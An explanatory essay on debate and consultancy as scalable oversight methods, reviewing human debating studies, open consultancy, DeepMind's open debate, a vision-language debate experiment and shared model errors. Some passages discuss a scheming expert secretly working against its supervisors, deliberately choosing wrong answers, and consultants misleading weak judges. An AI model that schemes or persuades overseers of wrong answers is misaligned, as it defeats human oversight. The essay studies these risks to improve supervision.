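At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for a motion and those who would argue against it had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' beliefs were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that helped its case. The table shows the gap between the two sides before and after the debate.

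| Measure | After preparation | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence, online competitions only (percentage points) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gap in donations was not statistically significant after preparation, but all three gaps were significant after the debate. None of the gaps changed significantly between the two surveys, so the debate didn't clearly undo the shift, although a modest reduction remains possible. On the second day of the online competitions, after debaters had also argued about other topics, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent of its post-debate size.

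Debaters paid attention to their opponents. In the online competitions, the average number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 during the debate. The debates also seem to have narrowed political differences. Debaters whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts supporting it before the debate, but only 1.4 points more inclined afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this political gap shrank because many people were arguing against their own politics, while the assigned roles kept reinforcing the gap between the two sides of the debate.

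Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among more experienced debaters, compared with 10 among the rest, but the more experienced debaters were no less prone to overrate their side's chances. The competitions' judges, themselves experienced debaters, predicted the shift quite well, so knowing about self-persuasion doesn't seem to prevent it.

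One-sided preparation partly caused these shifts. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and didn't fully correct for this when judging which side was stronger. The imbalance accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the shift in confidence, but only 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs.

There was also weak evidence that belief helps a debater win. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to match their assigned side scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

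These effects are small. A gap of 7.2 points between the sides means a typical debater moved by only 3 or 4 points, and the average effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Assigned debaters came to believe a little more in the side they argued, but few can have been fully converted to it.

Still, even a complete conversion would tell a judge nothing about the answer, because chance would have decided what the debater came to believe.

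### What carries over to language models

Nemeth's participants knew when a critic was playing a part, but a judge in an AI debate usually sees only the arguments, not the prompts that told the debaters what to defend. A judge who knew nothing about the prompts would have no reason to treat an assigned model and a sincere one differently if they wrote the same arguments, so sincerity could improve the verdict only by improving the arguments. If the judge knew that the models had chosen their sides, their choices could also count as evidence.

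Experimenters can tell the judge how the debaters got their sides. A judge who knows that the sides were assigned is in much the same position as a participant facing a devil's advocate whose own view is unknown, and might engage less with the arguments for that reason. But Nemeth's participants already had an opinion and were trying to reach agreement with the dissenter, so a judge who starts undecided and doesn't have to persuade anyone may react differently. Experimenters could test this well with Nemeth's method by showing every judge the same debate, telling half of them that the debaters chose their sides and the other half that the experimenter assigned them, and comparing the two groups' accuracy.

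Self-persuasion probably applies only partly to AI models. Prompting a model to defend an answer doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training, so there is no direct counterpart to the shift that lasted into the debaters' second day. Within a debate, however, the model's earlier speeches stay in the text it responds to and could bias what it says next, much as one-sided preparation biased the human debaters. This is another reason to measure a model's belief outside the debate.

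## One debater chooses its answer: Google DeepMind's open debate

Consultancy with a randomly assigned side is easy to beat, and Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* that this makes it a poor baseline for testing debate. He compared it to a one-round debate with one side removed at random. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make the same criticism in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. If debate beats this kind of consultancy, we learn that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

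Roger's alternative is a training method in which the expert chooses its side:

1. The expert picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification.
3. A non-expert judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate is the expert's reward.

In ordinary consultancy, the answer in step 1 is picked at random. After training, ordinary consultancy relies on the judge's verdict for new questions, while open consultancy uses whichever answer the expert picks.

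In the comments, one of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments defended the random assignment because it starts the judge at even odds, so a judge who simply defers can't score highly. The researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which the model defends the answer it expects to win against the answer next most likely to win. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy is useful for testing whether debate works, but thought that someone who wants answers from an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative.

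### Why a dishonest expert might still choose the truth

Roger argues that training can make an expert's motives irrelevant to which answer it chooses, even if it may be scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the people supervising it. Let c₁ be how convincing the judge would find the expert's best case for the correct answer, and c₂ how convincing the judge would find its best case for the wrong one. If training has made the expert as convincing as possible, it picks the correct answer whenever c₁ > c₂, whatever it would prefer the judge to believe.

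Open consultancy could even beat debate if the judge is unreliable. Suppose that c₁ and c₂ vary randomly and independently from case to case, following normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and with means of ε and −ε. The correct answer is then slightly more convincing on average. If ε is a tenth of σ, the judge of a single debate picks the correct answer only about 56 per cent of the time, because the random variation is usually larger than the difference between the means. An open consultant can't predict this variation, so its best policy is to always choose the answer that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one. Because training averages over many of the judge's decisions, the consultant becomes far more reliable than the judge.

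An open consultant can also work out the answer before committing to it. If a question depends on a long calculation, a debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, because the result may well support the opponent.

All this depends on c₁ being larger than c₂. A commenter who worked on scalable oversight saw no reason to expect this when an expert argues alone. The commenter could write one plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and each debater can attack the other's argument. Roger's example with the noisy judge assumes that seeing the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing they are, but much of the point of debate is to change that.

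Roger agreed that with very smart AIs, open consultancy would probably do worse than debate, but thought it unclear when and on which tasks this would start to matter. He also conceded that if the judge finds both answers equally convincing, a scheming expert can pick the wrong one every time. An expert assigned an answer at random would argue for the right one half the time.

### Sorting old debates by the model's own answer

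Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested open consultancy and introduced open debate in 2024. They used nine tasks, each with 128 questions that they had cut down to two possible answers:

- **Extractive tasks.** The experts could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The three tasks used the QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and expert explanations of difficult science questions.
- **Closed tasks.** Nothing was hidden, so the judge's only disadvantage was in knowledge or reasoning. The five tasks covered college-level knowledge, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and the same science questions without the explanations.
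- **Multimodal task.** Experts and judge both saw college-level questions with images.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, played all the experts in the main tests. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only one of the four that could read images. Debates ran for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn.

With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. On extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, also did better with debate than when answering alone without the text, but all of them did better still when they could read the text. On closed tasks, only GPT-3.5 improved significantly over answering alone, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after judging a debate between two copies of itself. More persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts on extractive tasks but made little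 difference on closed ones.

Kenton and colleagues built the open formats from debates and consultancies they had already run. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, letting it read the text in the extractive tasks. In each existing debate, two copies of the model had defended opposite answers, so one copy's assigned side always matched the model's direct answer. The team called this copy the protagonist and the other the antagonist. They had run each consultancy twice, once for each answer, and for open consultancy they kept the run in which the consultant's side matched its direct answer.

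The protagonist was therefore sincere only in that it defended the answer the model would have given. Its prompt assigned it that answer without telling it that the choice was its own. The judge wasn't told either, so it couldn't treat the choice of side as evidence. The antagonist wasn't sincere at all. We can't learn from the experiment whether models argue differently when they are free to pick a side, or whether judges then trust them more.

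It also means that open debate has nearly the same overall accuracy as assigned debate, because it uses the same debates with new labels. Accuracy changes much more for consultancy, because the sorting discards half the runs, including most of those where the consultant defended a wrong answer.

The labels are still useful for measuring how easily a model that already holds a wrong answer can persuade a weaker judge. This matters in training because a judge who is easily persuaded will reward the model for its existing mistakes and make them worse.

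### Following right experts and resisting wrong ones

The model's direct answer was correct on 88 per cent of the extractive questions, 84 per cent of the closed ones and 71 per cent of the multimodal ones. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong protagonist, but somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

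These two effects change overall accuracy in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on extractive tasks. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

Roger noticed in the forum discussion that, in the first version of these results, weak judges seemed to do worse than if they had just trusted the consultant. Kenton and colleagues checked their code and found that they had sorted the runs by the weak judge's direct answers instead of the consultant's. They then revised their plots, and the main change was higher accuracy for open consultancy.

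Which format comes out ahead depends on how often the expert is right. If the expert is right with probability q, the judge's overall accuracy is

q × a + (1 − q) × b,

where a is the judge's accuracy when the expert is right and b is its accuracy when the expert is wrong. Take some invented figures that follow the pattern above. In open consultancy, the judge believes the consultant 90 per cent of the time regardless, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. In open debate, the judge accepts a right protagonist 80 per cent of the time and rejects a wrong one 40 per cent of the time, so a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. The table applies these rates to the three levels of expert accuracy in the experiment.

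| Expert is right | Open consultancy | Open debate | Always believing the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 80.4% | 75.2% | 88% |
| 84% | 77.2% | 73.6% | 84% |
| 71% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 71% |

With these figures, consultancy does better if the expert is right more than 75 per cent of the time, and debate does better below that. The judge and the arguments are the same in every row, but a better expert gives the judge fewer chances to benefit from debate's main strength.

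In every row, the judge would have done best by believing the expert without reading anything. Sudhir and colleagues use this to argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. They describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Since current models mostly tell the truth, OpenTrust would beat any real oversight method when the judge is weak and the expert is strong, even though it involves no oversight. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which side to argue on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A future model might be less truthful, and no one could predict that from OpenTrust's score.

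They propose measuring how much better an expert does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the expert's answer when the expert argues for the true answer, and p(false) is the same thing when it argues for the false one. If we treat the invented rates above as the judge's probabilities, open consultancy scores log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0. The expert earns the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so training gives it no reason to be right. Open debate scores log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Neither score depends on how often the expert happens to be right at the moment.

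The same figures show that a judge's verdict may add little information even when accuracy looks good. If the expert is right 88 per cent of the time, acceptance by the consultancy judge leaves the chance that its answer is right at 88 per cent, while acceptance by the debate judge raises it to about 91 per cent. If the expert is right 71 per cent of the time, acceptance by the debate judge raises the chance to about 77 per cent.

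For training, then, I would put more weight on debate's resistance to wrong experts than on consultancy's higher accuracy in some of the tests. If the aim is to get the best answer today from a model known to be reliable, accuracy matters more, but I see little reason to use a weak judge in that case.

Sudhir and colleagues also ran a small test on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate gave true answers the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the judge was easier to manipulate when it could talk to the consultant. The agents argued for whichever answer the prompt gave them, so the test again measures what a model would gain by being truthful but doesn't show which answer it would choose.

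Recchia and colleagues found the same trade-off in people when they showed participants a model's arguments for both answers. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model had outperformed both the model and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the benefit may have come from people simply answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and believing the model when they didn't.

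An opponent can make a judge less likely to accept a right answer by presenting misleading arguments, which a judge who hears only from a consultant with the right answer never sees. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had chosen wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge didn't use this information. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by interpreting the question in a way that suited its answer.

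### Wrong answers come from harder questions

The team also compared open consultancy with ordinary assigned consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant defended the correct answer, but they were less accurate in open consultancy when it defended the wrong one. This doesn't necessarily mean that sincere consultants are more dangerous because they believe what they are saying.

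Kenton and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation. A consultant with an assigned side defends wrong answers to both easy and hard questions, whereas an open consultant does so only when the model has got the question wrong. Those questions are probably harder than average for the judge too.

Suppose consultants arguing for the wrong answer fool the judge on 30 per cent of easy questions and 80 per cent of hard ones. Assigned to defend the wrong answer to 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, they fool the judge on 24 easy ones and 16 hard ones, or 40 per cent overall. If the model gets only hard questions wrong, an open consultant defends wrong answers only on hard questions, and it fools the judge 80 per cent of the time when it does. The rate is twice as high because it leaves out the easy questions, even though the arguments are the same.

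This fits how the team built its data, since the open consultancies are a subset of the assigned ones. But a model might argue better for an answer it already holds, even if the prompt assigned it that answer, and the comparison can't separate this effect from the difficulty of the questions. The comparison between open debate and open consultancy is more reliable, because the expert is wrong on the same questions in both.

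Ordinary consultancy probably makes judges look better at spotting errors than they would be in practice, because many of the wrong answers they reject are ones no competent expert would offer.

### Letting both debaters choose

When the protagonist chooses the wrong answer, the antagonist defends the right one only because the experimenter assigned it that side. If asked directly, it would have given the same wrong answer as the protagonist. Open debate's advantage over open consultancy therefore comes from the assigned debater, which helps protect the judge from being misled by the sincere one.

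Roger said he didn't quite see what open debate was meant to add to ordinary debate, and preferred two other combinations he had described in *Open consultancy*. In what he calls distilled debate, developers ask an expert to predict who would win a debate and use the predicted winner as their answer. This keeps the benefit of rebuttals and averages out noise in the judge's decisions, but people no longer get a debate they can read and check. The other combination shows the judge an open consultant's reasoning alongside an ordinary debate. The judge then learns which answer the consultant chose and still hears the case against it, although the debaters may spend their time arguing about the consultant.

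Kenton and colleagues proposed a different next step, in which both debaters choose their own answers and may argue for the same one. They thought this might improve the judge's accuracy further. It would help when the model is right, since the judge would no longer hear an opponent's best case for a wrong answer.

When debaters choose their own answers, both may choose the same wrong one, which is why Michael and colleagues assigned sides. Two copies of one model would usually do so on exactly the questions where an assigned opponent had been most useful. Free choice works only if the debaters make different mistakes or the judge can reject an answer they both support, as some later formats allow.

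## Experts who debate only when they disagree: the image-question experiment

Adhikari and Lapata had different models debate each other, each defending the answer it had already given. The debaters could see an image that the judge couldn't, so the image took the place of the hidden story in the reading experiments. The experiment first appeared in a May 2025 preprint. The version published that November, *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), added further training results.

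### Finding the disagreements

The four debaters were open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They had different strengths. For example, the Molmo models describe images in detail, while Qwen2.5-VL is better at reasoning. The judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

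The questions came from three datasets:

- **MME** has 2,374 yes/no questions about perception and simple reasoning, such as whether a picture shows Python code.
- **MMMU** has college-level questions in many subjects. The team used 847 of them, all multiple-choice.
- **MathVista** tests mathematical reasoning about diagrams, charts and other images. The team used 540 questions with fixed answer options.

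The algorithm that builds the disagreement sets is short:

1. Take two of the four models and ask both the same question about the same image.
2. If their answers differ, add the question to that pair's disagreement set.
3. Repeat for every question and for all six pairs of models.

Checking whether two models disagree requires no answer key, so developers could use this method on questions whose answers nobody knows. The models disagreed on 26 to 34 per cent of the MME questions, 40 to 60 per cent of MathVista and 54 to 63 per cent of MMMU, depending on the pair.

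### Arguing about a picture the judge can't see

Each debate has two rounds. In the first, each debater lists what it can see in the image that is relevant to the question and uses these observations to argue for its answer. In the second, each debater reads both opening arguments, identifies the points of disagreement and replies to them.

The judge reads the debate and each debater's description of the image. Nothing checks these descriptions against the image, whereas software could check quotations against the story in the reading experiments. The judge can only notice when a debater's argument conflicts with that debater's description or other claims, or with common sense.

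Adhikari and Lapata took their criteria for good arguments from argumentation theory. The judge lists the observations each debater relies on, which the prompt calls premises, and scores each from 1 to 3 on three measures:

- **Relevance:** does the premise count for or against an answer?
- **Acceptability:** is it believable, and does it fit the debater's other premises?
- **Credibility:** does it give enough detail, and does it seem to come from the image itself?

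The judge is supposed to keep only the premises that score 3 on everything, compare them with the debater's description, and then choose an answer. On multiple-choice questions it may reject both debaters' answers and pick another option. The prompt does little to encourage this, because the judge has to say which of the two answers is right just before making a final choice from the full list.

Rewarding debaters for detail is risky when they can invent it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with a hallucinated description.

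One of the paper's sample judgments shows how the checks work. The question was whether an image contained fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counted two grey cars and one minivan, yet concluded that there were fewer cars. The other replied that one of the two grey vehicles was a tandem bicycle. The first debater's description of the image had mentioned only clouds and sky, and the judge sided with the second debater. But the judge didn't follow its instructions exactly. It gave the winner's premises a middling score for acceptability, then wrote that they had scored high on everything.

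In a less encouraging sample debate, the two Molmo models disagreed about whether a map of hospital beds per person showed a higher figure for New Jersey than for Georgia. In the first round, the debater defending "no" said Georgia was the darker state, and its opponent said New Jersey was. In the second round, each adopted the other's description but kept its own answer. The debater defending "yes" then argued that the answer was yes because New Jersey did *not* have the higher figure. Both had started by arguing what they believed, but by the end neither gave a coherent reason for its answer.

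### Accuracy on the disputed questions

The table shows how often each expert was right by itself on its disagreement sets, and how accurate the answers were after consultancy and after debate. The consultancy was open, because each expert argued for its own answer while the judge questioned it.

| Expert | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
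| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate did best in every row, but the rise of nearly 29 points for Molmo-7B-O could come from adding a second expert rather than from the debating itself. Molmo-7B-O's opponents were all better than it was, so a judge who sided against it every time would also have improved on its answers. Qwen2.5-VL's row is a harder test because it was the strongest expert. There, debate scored 5.5 points higher than the expert alone and only 0.6 higher than consultancy.

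These gains also apply only to disputed questions. When two experts agree, their answer stands, so the gain on a whole dataset is

d × (j − e),

where d is the share of questions they disagree on, j is the judge's accuracy on those questions and e is the expert's accuracy on them. If debate added 5.5 points to Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on every disagreement set, it would add between 1.4 and 3.3 points on the whole datasets.

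The gain from debate varied, and debate sometimes lowered accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata report that accuracy fell on MME when they paired Molmo-7B-O with Qwen2.5-VL. The published figures show why this was a hard case for the judge. The two models disagreed on 28.2 per cent of the questions, and when they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Qwen2.5-VL was 12.8 points more accurate overall, so it must have been the only one right on 20.5 per cent of the questions, and Molmo-7B-O on 7.7 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL was therefore right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements, and a judge would have to be right more often than that to improve on accepting Qwen2.5-VL's answer every time.

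It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge's own abilities. The judge had more than four times as many parameters as any debater and was trained to reason. One MMMU question, for instance, shows a picture of a saccharin molecule and asks how many such molecules a given set of atoms could make. A text-only model that knows the formula for saccharin can answer without the picture. The preprint describes debate as a way for weaker models to supervise stronger ones, but the published abstract more accurately calls the judge "blind".

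Adhikari and Lapata didn't report how well the judge did by itself, or with the descriptions but no debate. Consultancy is a partial control because it used the same judge. But in a debate, the judge also got a second description of the image and learned which two answers were in dispute. Either could have helped even if the arguments were poor.

The judge might also favour Qwen2.5-VL, which belongs to the same model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. Those judges graded answers without hearing arguments, however, and Qwen2.5-VL didn't win suspiciously often in this experiment.

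### Experts who win more often than they are right

Adhikari and Lapata also plotted each expert's win rate against its accuracy. An expert wins when the judge's answer matches its own, and one that wins exactly as often as it is right falls on the diagonal. They call an expert "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it is often right but fails to convince the judge.

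In debate, more accurate experts generally won more often, and a line fitted to the results was close to the diagonal. The exception was LLaVA-OneVision, which won less often on the datasets where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every expert except Qwen2.5-VL fell in the "deceptive" region, with low accuracy and a high win rate. No expert was evasive in either format.

"Deceptive" is a misleading word here because these experts were defending their own answers, so they could mislead the judge without intending to. The plot shows whether an expert is more persuasive than its accuracy warrants. That would be a problem for oversight whatever the expert believes.

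The rules of the two formats also account for part of the contrast between them. In a debate, the judge can side with only one of two conflicting answers, so on yes/no questions the two experts' win rates must add up to 100 per cent, as their accuracies do. In consultancy, each expert sees the judge separately, so both can win on the same question. A judge who believed every consultant would give both a win rate of 100 per cent, although on average they would be right only half the time. Allowing the judge to accept two incompatible answers is a real weakness of consultancy, but debate prevents this simply by requiring the judge to choose.

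A point on the diagonal also doesn't mean that the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose one expert is right in 60 per cent of yes/no disagreements, and the judge sides with it in a random 60 per cent of them. Both experts' win rates would match their accuracy, but the judge would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it had always sided with the better expert. The judge's accuracy on the disagreement sets is therefore better evidence for debate than the experts' win rates.

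### Training models on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts as training data. The judge model rewrote each of its judgments as a short explanation that didn't mention the debate and read as though the judge could see the image. They fine-tuned vision-language models to produce these explanations when given the image and the question. No one corrected the verdicts, so the training set included the judge's mistakes.

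Each model was tested on a dataset it hadn't trained on. In the preprint, training on debates raised average accuracy across the three datasets by 6.8 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that hadn't debated, and by 4.3 points for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on MMMU rose from 46.4 to 51.1 per cent, a gain of 4.7 points, although the preprint's text gives the gain as 6.3.

For that MMMU test, the team had trained only on MathVista debates, because the more numerous yes/no questions from MME taught the model to ignore multiple-choice options. In the published version they trained on debates from both datasets, and the gain on MMMU shrank to 3 points. They also added two Qwen models, one of which hadn't taken part in the debates. The table gives the published results for all questions combined.

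| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.4% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.1% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

MME supplies 63 per cent of the questions, so it dominates these totals. Results on the other datasets were more mixed. Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 56.7 to 53.0 per cent on MathVista after training on debates. For the three stronger models, debate beat consultancy by 0.6 to 2 points overall, although consultancy supplied twice as many training examples.

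The models improved even though about four in ten of the judge's verdicts after debate were wrong. They may have learned more from how a larger reasoning model explains its reasoning than from the answers. Training on explanations that the judge wrote without hearing a debate would show how much the debates contributed, but the experiment didn't include this.

This training also didn't reward any model for winning, so we can't tell from it whether a debater would stay sincere under pressure to persuade. Adhikari and Lapata left reinforcement learning to future work, and in 2026 Kenton and colleagues used it to train a strong model on a weaker judge's verdicts.

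### Sincere debaters with nothing to compare them to

Neither version of the experiment includes debates with assigned sides, although Adhikari and Lapata present sincerity as an improvement on role-playing. The gains could come from using different models, debating only disputed questions or having a capable judge, none of which requires a debater to believe its answer.

The debaters' instructions weaken the contrast further, because they refer to "the answer assigned to you" and don't mention that the model chose it. To the debater, this looks much like an ordinary assigned debate, as it did for the protagonist in Kenton and colleagues' open debates. The judge's prompt doesn't mention this choice either, so sincerity could affect the verdict only by changing the arguments.

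A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could run each debate twice with the same pairs of models and the same disagreement sets, once with each model defending its own answer and once with the answers swapped. The judge would face the same choice both times. If the judge were more accurate when the models defended their own answers, sincerity would account for some of that accuracy.

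Later research on images hasn't filled this gap. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compares forms of multi-agent debate on text and image tasks and finds that collaborative formats consistently do better than adversarial ones. But it measures how well groups of models answer questions, not whether a judge who can't see the image can supervise them.

### Mistakes that never reach the judge

When both experts make the same mistake, they have nothing to debate. The published figures for MME imply that this happened on 8.1 per cent of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL was wrong on 17.1 per cent and LLaVA-OneVision on 25.4 per cent, which makes 42.5 in total. They disagreed on 26.3 per cent, and exactly one of them was wrong each time. The remaining 16.2 counts each shared mistake twice.

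When Qwen2.5-VL was paired with LLaVA-OneVision, 47 per cent of its mistakes never reached the judge, so even a perfect judge could have raised its accuracy only from 82.9 to 91.9 per cent. In the other pairs, between 42 and 55 per cent of the more accurate model's mistakes never reached the judge.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states this limit generally. If a method always outputs one of its members' answers, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the members get wrong. Adhikari and Lapata's judge can escape the limit by choosing a third answer to a multiple-choice question, but only when the experts disagree. Adding more experts has limited benefit. Chen tested 67 models on a set of competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent.

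Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the same blind spot with true and false written claims. They used simple classifiers to predict from each of 15 models' internal activations whether a claim was true. When the more accurate of two classifiers labelled a false claim as true, the other labelled it as false only about 40 per cent of the time.

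An obvious remedy is to pair models that are less alike, but this has limits. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on MME, p₁p₂ is 4.3 per cent and ρ comes to about 0.23. If the correlation disappeared completely, they would still both be wrong on 4.3 per cent of the questions, which is a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type it rose slightly.

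The evidence is mixed on whether different vision models make the same errors. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models, including members of the Molmo, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL families, on a large set of everyday image questions. Their results had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, so even unrelated models tended to get the same questions wrong. But *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between models with different architectures on MMMU, one of the datasets that Adhikari and Lapata used.

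Commercial models share errors too. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both models in a pair missed about a third of the questions that at least one of them got wrong, usually for the same kind of reason. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that they shared more mistakes, even across companies.

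Developers can look for some of these errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. This misses cases where both consistently choose the wrong claim, so the team also trained a detector to find suspicious agreements. Of the 10 per cent of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious, 31 to 48 per cent were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 18 per cent of claims picked at random. The detector was much less reliable on unfamiliar datasets.

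A developer could send the suspicious agreements to a debate, but one of the experts would then have to argue against its own answer. Adhikari and Lapata wanted to avoid this role-playing, but it may be necessary for the questions their method leaves out.

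## Two debaters and more than two possible answers

When two experts disagree about a yes/no question, one of them must be right, but on a multiple-choice question both can be wrong, and the judge may have to choose between two wrong answers. This problem was already present in the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, where an image could show any of ten digits and only two debaters argued about it.

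### Ten digits and a liar

Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge, trained to recognise a digit from a few of its inked pixels, picked at random. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. In the debate, both debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one inked pixel to the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them. One debater argued for the true digit, and the other tried to make the judge pick a wrong one. Before each move, both tried out thousands of continuations and used the judge to score them, so the results are closer to perfect play than to what trained debaters would achieve.

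In one version, the liar didn't have to name a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. In the other version, the liar committed to one wrong digit in advance, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one. The team played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won overall if any of these lies succeeded.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
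|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures average over who went first, which mattered a good deal when the liar was uncommitted. In those games, with four pixels, the honest debater won 68.4 per cent when it moved second and 51.0 per cent when it moved first. The gap fell to about three points when the liar was committed.

Commitment helps because the honest debater knows which lie it has to refute and can choose its pixels accordingly. Pixels from the top bar of a 7 help to show that the digit isn't a 1, but may do little to rule out a 9. Without commitment, the honest debater needs one set of pixels that defeats every lie at once, rather than a set for each lie. The judge also has eight fewer digits to consider, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement. If the pixels were fixed, commitment would make no difference, because the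 true digit beats all nine others in separate comparisons only if it has the highest score of the ten.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which prevented the honest debater from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

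The experimenters made one debater honest, so someone always defended the true digit. Their general game doesn't guarantee that anyone will defend the best answer. In the holiday debate, the judge compares Alaska with Bali even if Hawaii would be better than both. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should still win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The verdict then shows only that Bali is better than Alaska.

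Irving and colleagues rely on training to fix this, by teaching Alice to open with an answer that no alternative beats. Two debaters can then handle any number of answers, as long as the judge compares each pair correctly and Bob can always find a better answer when there is one. Models without debate training may not always find that better answer.

### Keeping the correct answer and one wrong one

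Most experiments avoid the problem by reducing each question to the correct answer and one wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the most tempting wrong answer, while Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments, kept a random one. Both methods require knowing the correct answer, so they work for testing debate but not for supervising a model on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The shortcut also makes the questions easier. With k options, a judge who guesses is right with probability 1/k, and cutting the list to two raises this to 1/2. If the judge knows the answer to a share g of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

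g + (1 − g)/k.

A judge who knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest would score, on average, 46 per cent with ten options, 55 per cent with four and 70 per cent with two. An accuracy of 70 per cent on two-option questions therefore overstates how many answers the judge knows.

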